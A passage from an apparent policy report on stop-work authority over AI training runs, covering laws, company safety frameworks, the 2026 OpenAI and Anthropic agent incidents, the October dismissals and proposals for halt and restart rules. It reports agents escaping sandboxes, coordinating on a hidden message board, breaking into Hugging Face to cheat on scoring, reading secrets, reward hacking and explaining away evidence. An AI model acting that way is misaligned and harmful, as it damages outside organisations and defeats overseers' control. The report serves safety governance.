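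The argument is weaker for the halt clauses. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that satisfies SB 53, but the instruction to "halt further development" is in its *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does rule out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Both companies have kept their most specific promises to stop in policies they describe as their own rather than as legal obligations.

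New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published frameworks and incident reports. It leaves staff protection largely to the state's general labour law, which allows employees to disclose, object to or refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protects a researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous training run, but the protection does not extend to halting the run for everyone.

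Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblowing directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A 1989 directive on workplace safety goes further. If workers face a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others and cannot reach their superior, employers must let them take appropriate steps to avoid it, and may not penalise them unless they were careless. This rule comes closest to protecting somebody who stops an AI system. It might cover an engineer who cannot reach a manager at three in the morning and shuts down an agent attacking a hospital's computers, but it is unlikely to cover one who halts a training run because of a worrying test result while the manager is in the next room.

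American rights to refuse work that endangers one's own life are of little use here, because the people in danger from a model are mostly outside the company, like the drivers under the Miami footbridge. None of these laws clearly protects an engineer who stops colleagues' work. American construction workers also lack clear legal protection for doing this, but many of their employers promise not to punish them for it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such promise.

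The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, also deals mainly with reporting. It would give a federal remedy to people who report AI security flaws or violations.

### Governments that can say stop

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop, and none fully specified when a system may start again. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but leaves many questions open about who may press it and when. The European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine providers that do not comply.

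American state laws require developers to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. When the federal government wanted to stop a release in June 2026, it used export controls. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, three days after the company released one of them to the public. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried officials, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

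The government never published the order or its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", which is a fair request. A British prohibition notice, by comparison, includes the reasons for it and can be appealed.

Congress had not created such a process when Perez was writing in October 2026. An executive order signed a week before the government's move against Anthropic does not specify who may order a halt, and states expressly that it does not authorise mandatory approval before release. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026. Perez argues that talk of a kill switch makes stopping a system sound like an engineering problem, when the law first has to settle who may stop it, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop comes too late or was a mistake.

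Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for agents and physical harms. The sample includes only reported incidents, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general. But the finding on agents suggests that a legal right to stop one would achieve little at a company without the technical means to do it.

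### Should executives alone decide?

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument against a pause of many months, but a much weaker one against stopping one run for a day to look into a strange result, because a day's delay would hardly change a company's competitive position.

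A better argument for central decisions is that test results, security reports and knowledge of rivals' models come from different teams, and some of this information is too sensitive to share widely. An employee who sees one alarming result may not know that another team has already explained it. OpenAI's rule that its advisory group cannot "filibuster" also makes some sense, because an urgent decision should not have to wait for a committee. But these are stronger reasons for restricting who can restart work than who can stop it. The offshore rule separates the two decisions, and a mistaken halt to training would usually waste some computing time and cause a delay.

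Critics doubt that anyone at these companies is in a position to refuse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it hardly specified how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may decide without it. The group must also try to recommend measures that are as "non-disruptive as possible". The board can reverse a decision, but only if it knows about the decision. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company disputes.

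Anthropic has a somewhat stronger check. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created to help choose its directors, must both approve the risk report if the company wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are just as risky. Executives' reasoning is most likely to be self-serving in that situation. In other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a decision. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

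In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR and three other outside organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring (described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They may well notice dangers that staff have missed or come to accept. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive would still decide whether to act on their findings.

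## The AI training halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training and testing in 2026, after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. Staff at OpenAI had seen agents getting around their restrictions about seven weeks before anyone stopped the runs responsible. Anthropic found the break-ins by its agents only when it searched old records. Both companies have published long accounts of what the agents did, but much less about who decided to stop or restart the work.

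### What OpenAI's staff saw

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for completing them. For many of these tasks, the agents were not supposed to use the internet or communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left the first note for others on a shared server on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but OpenAI did not halt training at that point.

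On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and recognised the message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July.

Responders investigated on 5 July, found that the agents had taken control, and took the server offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and had a rebuilt server running that night. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

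Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

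Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that another hesitated because the target was a real company, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But most refusals, like a worker's refusal of a dangerous task, left everyone else free to carry on.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about activity inside the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of one of OpenAI's machines. The next day the company realised that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had already disclosed. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using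 that family of research models, but six days later it found and shut down another version.

### Why the early signs did not lead to a stop

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents implied. It acknowledges weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings, and says some of them should have led to an earlier response. But it does not say whether the team that saw the activity in May told anyone, or whether its members thought they could stop a run themselves.

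The explanation is believable but incomplete. The incident responders knew about the message board by 27 June, at least a week before their leaders restarted the tests without knowing about it. As at Texas City, where managers decided against a startup and nobody told the crew, the information did not reach everyone in the organisation who needed it.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. ExploitGym requires agents to break into software, so someone on call could easily have mistaken signs of hacking for normal test activity. That would resemble what happened on the Deepwater Horizon, where the "bladder effect" explanation made a worrying reading seem familiar. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone was afraid to stop the run, though the company would have little reason to disclose that someone was.

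The restart on 7 July was the more serious mistake. The responders had good evidence that they had closed particular holes in the server, but they apparently did not ask why agents had spent weeks looking for holes, or whether the same agents would look for more. Waiting a few more days to find out would have delayed some test results. The decision was also easier than the one on 27 June, because the tests had already stopped.

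Nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent account of these decisions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning. But their remit did not cover the events in training or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

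### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI halted work in stages. Immediately after the break-in, it paused runs on its research computers in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra, its next major model, that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

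The best-known halt was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while staff carried out smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved, and it was still on hold on 26 August.

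OpenAI restarted workloads one at a time, with safety research among the first. Each workload had to meet the new security requirements, so teams had to show that they were ready before resuming. This was much closer to a proper pre-startup review than the 7 July restart was. However, OpenAI has not published what evidence would be enough to let the largest run resume.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also introduced an emergency stop-work rule. Automated monitors now examine agents' actions and written reasoning during training and testing. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

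*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but people still have to act. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

The main strength of OpenAI's rule is that responders who can't explain an alarm have to pause, without first persuading a manager that disaster is likely. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew kept working because nobody could prove that the well was flowing. If OpenAI's rule had applied to the alarm of 19 July, responders would have had to stop the runs at about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

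OpenAI says its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a favourable test, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The time limit seems reasonable for an attack like this one. An alert may take up to 30 minutes to go out, so a pause could come an hour after the monitors detect a problem. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator control of several groups of machines.

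The rule has two important gaps. An automated alarm triggers it, but in late May it was people who noticed the problem. An engineer who sees something strange that the monitors missed has no published right to pause the run, although OpenAI plans to include employees' observations in its escalation process. The rule also does not specify who decides if the three teams disagree, or who may restart the work. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which implies that the old ones were not clear enough.

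Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule. OpenAI has not published how often the top-level alarm sounds. Staff who receive several false alarms a night will probably dismiss alarms more quickly, and something similar has already happened at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic had interrupted its training twice before the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, staff noticed odd habits in a model called Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its trainers intended. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed, losing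 three days of training.

By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises, faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. Anthropic does not say that training itself stopped. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and each of these had to be fixed and given a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

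Even so, some flawed environments stayed in use after human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated monitors' flags as false alarms. Anthropic has not said how many environments were involved or why the reviewers dismissed the flags. Its staff could not keep up with the number of flags, so haste is a likely reason. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that such mistakes matter. The company trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows the kind of behavior a freeze is meant to prevent, but ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed tasks, so the results do not show how much of that behavior this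 freeze prevented.

### Anthropic's pauses after the July incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in August it found a fourth, from January. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no access. These runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records of test runs, and did so afterwards, so anyone was unlikely to see a problem in time to stop it. Anthropic says that in the January case the model broke into other organisations' systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

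On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties and, briefly, its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Before restarting its own tests, it moved the high-risk ones to stronger isolation and added a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better version of the blocking system.

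Anthropic first described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they believed the internet was a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that it was real. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in tests. A rule like OpenAI's is therefore safer if the alarm depends on the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

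METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to records and staff. Its published reviews of Anthropic instead concern the company's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders will find that judgement hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it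 could help other developers.

### Who gave the orders

Neither company has named the person who ordered any of its training pauses. Anthropic's account says only "we" for each one.

| Halt | Who stopped the work | Who approved a restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, after the outage of 4 July | Responders took the server offline | Not public |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, 19 July | Incident responders | Nobody by 26 August |
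| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Not public | Nobody by 26 August |
| Anthropic's February rollback | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's April freeze | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's pauses after the July incidents | Not public | Not public |

The companies' frameworks give such decisions to their most senior executives, who may well have made them. But OpenAI's responders evidently could stop a test on 19 July, the closest example to stop-work authority in use in either company's account. It is unclear whether they needed permission, so it is also unclear whether a less senior engineer could have done the same in May.

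The public knows that the Commerce Department ordered one of that year's halts, on 12 June, against two Anthropic models. The order stopped a release, not training, so it affected customers at once. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, members of Congress from both parties asked for more information, and Representative Josh Gottheimer said he was preparing a bill to require testing of the most advanced models. Leaders at the G7 summit reportedly discussed a scheme to guarantee access for trusted countries. If a government can withdraw a model without explanation, its allies have reason to worry about their supply, even if it was right about the danger.

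### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

After the incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of advanced AI if necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives much of the credit for the letter to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

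Both companies cite the break-ins as a reason for the training pauses, and the break-ins are enough to explain them. Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions".

The letter asks for a way to slow the whole industry, not for a right to halt a particular run. Signing it was also fairly safe for employees, because their own executives signed too. An engineer who wants to interrupt a colleague's experiment at night has no executives acting with them.

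### The October dismissals

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information in violation of its policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

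The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason only verbally and objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was part of the job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting work and did not remove it when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers also deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

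Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if people can now be fired for behaviour that was normal last month, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to limit its work with METR. That has not happened so far, since METR is among the outside evaluators OpenAI is bringing into the company.

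There is too little public evidence to decide who is right. An employer can have good reasons to dismiss people over confidential information and to keep the details private, and the three researchers have an interest in having their version believed. The dispute is also about sharing information rather than stopping a run, so it isn't a case of an employer punishing someone for halting work.

It may still make a halt less likely, because OpenAI's remaining staff cannot tell from the company's public statements what their colleagues did wrong. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's "model pause" in place until there is independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

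## Designing a credible right to halt at an AI developer

After the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI promised to clarify who may stop a training run or test and who may approve a restart. Researchers have been proposing answers since at least 2023. Some would let any employee call a short halt, as workers can on a drilling rig. Others would give the power to a named executive, an outside supervisor or an automatic system. A developer will probably need a combination, because employees can act faster than an outside supervisor but are easier to overrule.

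### The proposals

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early set of suggestions for models that customers were already using, asked developers to consider Toyota's andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to pause production. Amazon had adapted the idea so that customer-support staff could withdraw a product after reports of defects. *Deployment Corrections* also argued for automatic stops where people would be too slow, for example to prevent the theft of a model's weights, and for manual stops where nobody had foreseen the danger. It did not specify how a developer should divide the authority.

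*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies stop-work authority to training runs. It assumes that the US government has brought all development of the most advanced AI into one project. Even a junior member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by calling a designated point of contact, who would carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who called the halt might then have an hour to justify it to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Unless someone resolved the concern at a lower level, the board would decide whether to resume training, and the technical team would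 first have to present a safety case.

This is the closest of these proposals to stop-work authority, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent along with the andon cord. But a single national project would have no domestic competitors, so the plan avoids one of the main obstacles to a pause at a private company.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) worry that many people can raise a doubt while nobody has clear authority to act on it. They want each developer to publish who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent. An acceptable answer would include a named person, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation. A company that has done neither should say so. Before every important decision, staff would also record who supplied the evidence,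 who challenged the proposed decision and who will make it. The public would learn the decision-maker's name but not the challengers', so that junior staff could object more safely.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also place an independent supervisory team inside each developer. The team could block three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, but these evaluators can only observe, warn and publish. Developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisory teams, so no company could cut off its own team's pay.

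A company could publish the names next week without anyone else's agreement. The supervisor's power to stop work needs a contract and eventually a law, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops on training and release take effect only once enough developers have signed. That protects the first company to sign, but it also lets a few reluctant companies keep the supervisor powerless for years. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in decision records. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, which show that such checks are common but not that they would work at an AI developer.

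### Four kinds of stop compared

The table gives one possible version of each kind of stop, based on these proposals and on practice in other industries. The time limits are suggestions.

| | Any employee | Named officer | Outside supervisor | Automatic trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | One run, test or group of agents | Anything the company runs | A published list of major steps | Actions that monitors can detect |
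| Trigger | A warning nobody can explain | A preset limit or the officer's judgement | Missing evidence or a disputed restart | A breach of a set boundary |
| Holding state | Run saved and paused | Chosen with the engineers | Next step blocked | Access cut, records kept |
| Time limit | One hour, then an officer decides | Three days, then the board decides | Two weeks, unless an independent body extends it | None; staff must reset it |
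| Who restarts | An officer outside the team | The officer and a second signatory | The independent body | An officer outside the team |
| Protection | No loss of job, pay or bonus | Only the board can dismiss | Pay from a common fund | Nobody can disable it alone |
| Appeal | To the supervisor | To the supervisor | To a panel or court | To the officer |
| Drill | A practice stop every year | Calls at night and weekends | Observes the others' drills | Staged breaches |
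| Published count | Stops, and requests refused | Stops and overrides | Stops, and decisions not to act | Trips and false alarms |

### What to stop, and on what evidence

A developer should list what an employee may halt, to avoid the doubt that arose at the Richmond refinery over whether "stop work" covered a whole unit. One training run, one test or one group of agents is a sensible limit. Halting everything at the company would disrupt far more work and requires someone who knows what else is running, so that power belongs with the officer.

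Stopping one run may require action in several places. Perez identifies six where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Even if the model stops producing output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already sent. An employee cannot be expected to find and stop all of this activity at night. According to its technical report, OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or test. An employee's stop should use the same tools.

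The trigger for a halt should depend on what the person calling it can know. An employee should be able to halt work over an unexplained warning or a missing measurement, which should have been enough to stop work on the Deepwater Horizon. The officer also needs preset limits, because someone under pressure to deliver a model can always find a reason to wait for more evidence.

The outside supervisor is better placed to ask whether the company has finished checking the last model before it starts the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They also want each developer to commit in advance to what it must complete before the next major step. They acknowledge that a long check can still be a poor one, so the two times are only a warning sign.

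Automatic trips work best when an agent crosses a clear boundary, such as reaching the open internet. They work less well when an agent drifts from its task through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened, so trips may eventually cover some of these cases too.

### Who may call the stop

OpenAI's experience gives mixed evidence on whether employees notice things that monitors miss. Its staff saw agents misusing a shared server in May 2026, weeks before the break-ins. But LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that an earlier monitor flagged every interaction that employees had formally reported, as well as others. That comparison leaves out anything employees saw but did not report, and a right to stop might matter most in those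 cases.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the point of contact has to carry out the employee's order. If the contact could refuse, the employee would only have a right to request a stop, like a Californian refinery worker's right to recommend a shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse also discusses a version like this, in which staff submit requests that the compliance or risk-monitoring team must review quickly. Nobody knows how quickly a model could become dangerous, so it is unclear whether that review would be fast enough. If a stop lasts only an hour, there is little reason to make people ask first.

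A named officer knows more than most employees about security, other test results and what customers depend on. But the officer will sometimes be asleep or travelling, and may have approved the run. *Deployment Corrections* recommends deciding in advance who takes over if the top decision-makers are unavailable. An outside supervisor has fewer conflicts of interest but also needs someone on call to halt work outside office hours. The automatic trip works at all hours, but staff may have set its limits too loosely.

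The system must also check who is giving the order. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent obeyed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. The identity check and the switch itself therefore need to be outside the agent's control.

### A safe holding state and a time limit

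Engineers can easily put a training run into a holding state by saving a copy of the model, pausing the run and keeping its logs. For agents, they should revoke credentials and look for scheduled tasks before assuming everything has stopped. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

A released model is harder to halt because hospitals or utilities may rely on it. *Deployment Corrections* suggests keeping access open for safety-critical customers, or moving users to an older model, non-AI software or human operators. An officer can choose between these options, but an ordinary employee probably cannot. This is a reason to let employees only request a halt to a released model, unless the company has prepared a fallback that anyone can switch on. An outside supervisor can avoid the problem by blocking a release before customers depend on the model. An automatic trip should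 block the specific action and end the agent's task, as Anthropic's new system does.

Short time limits make a broad right to stop work easier to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse would require more senior approval the longer a pause lasts. If the time limit expires before anyone has made a decision, the run should stay paused until a named officer signs for the restart. If it resumed automatically, a manager who disliked the stop could end it by not responding. Keeping the run paused also gives the officer a good reason to respond.

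Perez describes a stronger version of this default, in which chips would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation. The company would find it much harder to ignore a regulator, but whoever controlled the renewals would have enormous power over it. Perez mainly proposes a more limited emergency law, which would let the responsible agency order cloud companies and similar firms to interrupt specified agent activity. The agency would give reasons for each order and set conditions for resumption, and the order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a continuing need.

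### Restarting the work

An offshore platform has one person who approves restarts, and a training run needs someone equally easy to identify, from outside the team whose deadline is at stake. A board is too slow to handle every false alarm, but it suits cases where the cause remains unknown or the officer and the supervisor disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes requiring a supermajority board vote before a model moves to each new stage of development.

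*Deployment Corrections* points to the pauses in Covid-19 vaccine trials as a possible model. When a participant fell ill, the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended a full restart, a continued pause or a slow restart with more testing, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. An AI developer could similarly resume a halted run with fewer tools or no network access, which would let staff collect evidence without fully restarting it.

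The evidence should show why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI's repairs of 5 July worked for only a few days, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty patch may reinforce bad behaviour, for example by teaching a model to hide it. Someone should also have to explain the model's behaviour before resetting an automatic trip.

The employee who called the stop should see the explanation for the restart and be able to object in writing, but not veto it, because a veto would give one mistaken person too much power. Sending the objection automatically to the outside supervisor would make an officer consider how the restart would look to someone else.

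### Protection, pay and appeal

Many developers already encourage staff to speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for its speak-up culture, citing its protections for people who report problems and its promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress safety concerns. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a good safety culture can make refusing to proceed more legitimate, but somebody still has to stop the work. A developer that wants employees to stop runs should promise them and its contractors in writing that nobody will lose a job, pay or bonus for stopping a run in good faith, even if stopping was a mistake.

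Pay matters more in a long pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that researchers might leave for a rival if their company stopped developing more capable models. It recommends giving staff early warning, other projects and paid time off. Readers added that companies could assign everyone a "pause role" in advance and pay staff more in cash and less in shares, which would probably fall in value during a pause. The author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the companies are run, but researchers whose wealth depends on the next model do have a reason to dislike a colleague who delays it.

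The officer needs protection from the chief executive, and the outside supervisor needs it from the company as a whole, so Rosenbacke and colleagues stress who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays their pension. Even an independent supervisor may still fail to act. They note that the Swiss bank regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023, so they would record and review a supervisor's decisions not to act. An automatic trip needs an equivalent protection, a rule that no single engineer can switch it off or raise its limits.

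Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a review process for employees whom the company overrules, modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review the dispute, and the employee could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. This would work well for a disagreement over a restart, but anonymity would be impossible for an engineer who stopped a run while they were the only one on shift.

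The company also needs an appeal process. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fast appeal against the supervisor's stops, with any override published along with the name and reasons of the person who made it. The run should stay paused during the appeal unless the reviewers decide otherwise, just as work in Britain normally stays stopped during an appeal against an immediate prohibition notice.

### Practising the stop and counting it

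On 27 February 2026, an escalator at a Boston-area station caught Steven McCluskey's clothing and trapped him. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and that he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The two incidents suggest that a button and permission to press it are not enough to get people to act, though they cannot prove that the campaign worked.

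Trained professionals also fail to stop when they should. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. A useful drill would therefore have a junior researcher stop a real run while a senior colleague insists that the run is fine. The company should measure how long the last AI agent takes to stop, as well as how long somebody takes to answer the phone.

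Hastings-Woodhouse offers CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence warnings, as a model. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and officials still practise delivering messages in under ten minutes. A developer could test its named officer by calling at night and its automatic trip by staging an escape. The outside supervisor should watch these tests and practise its own stop.

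As at industrial sites, a count of stops is hard to interpret by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. A developer should also publish how many requests from employees it refused, how long each pause lasted and how many alarms were false. It could do this without revealing much about its models.

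### An illustration: alerts in a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, or $50,000 an hour in total. Monitors raise 100 serious alerts a year, of which 95 are false alarms. Staff can explain 76 of the false alarms within half an hour. The other 24 alerts, including the five genuine ones, take four hours to investigate. Each stop wastes another hour, because engineers have to restart the run and repeat the work done since the last saved copy. All these figures are assumptions.

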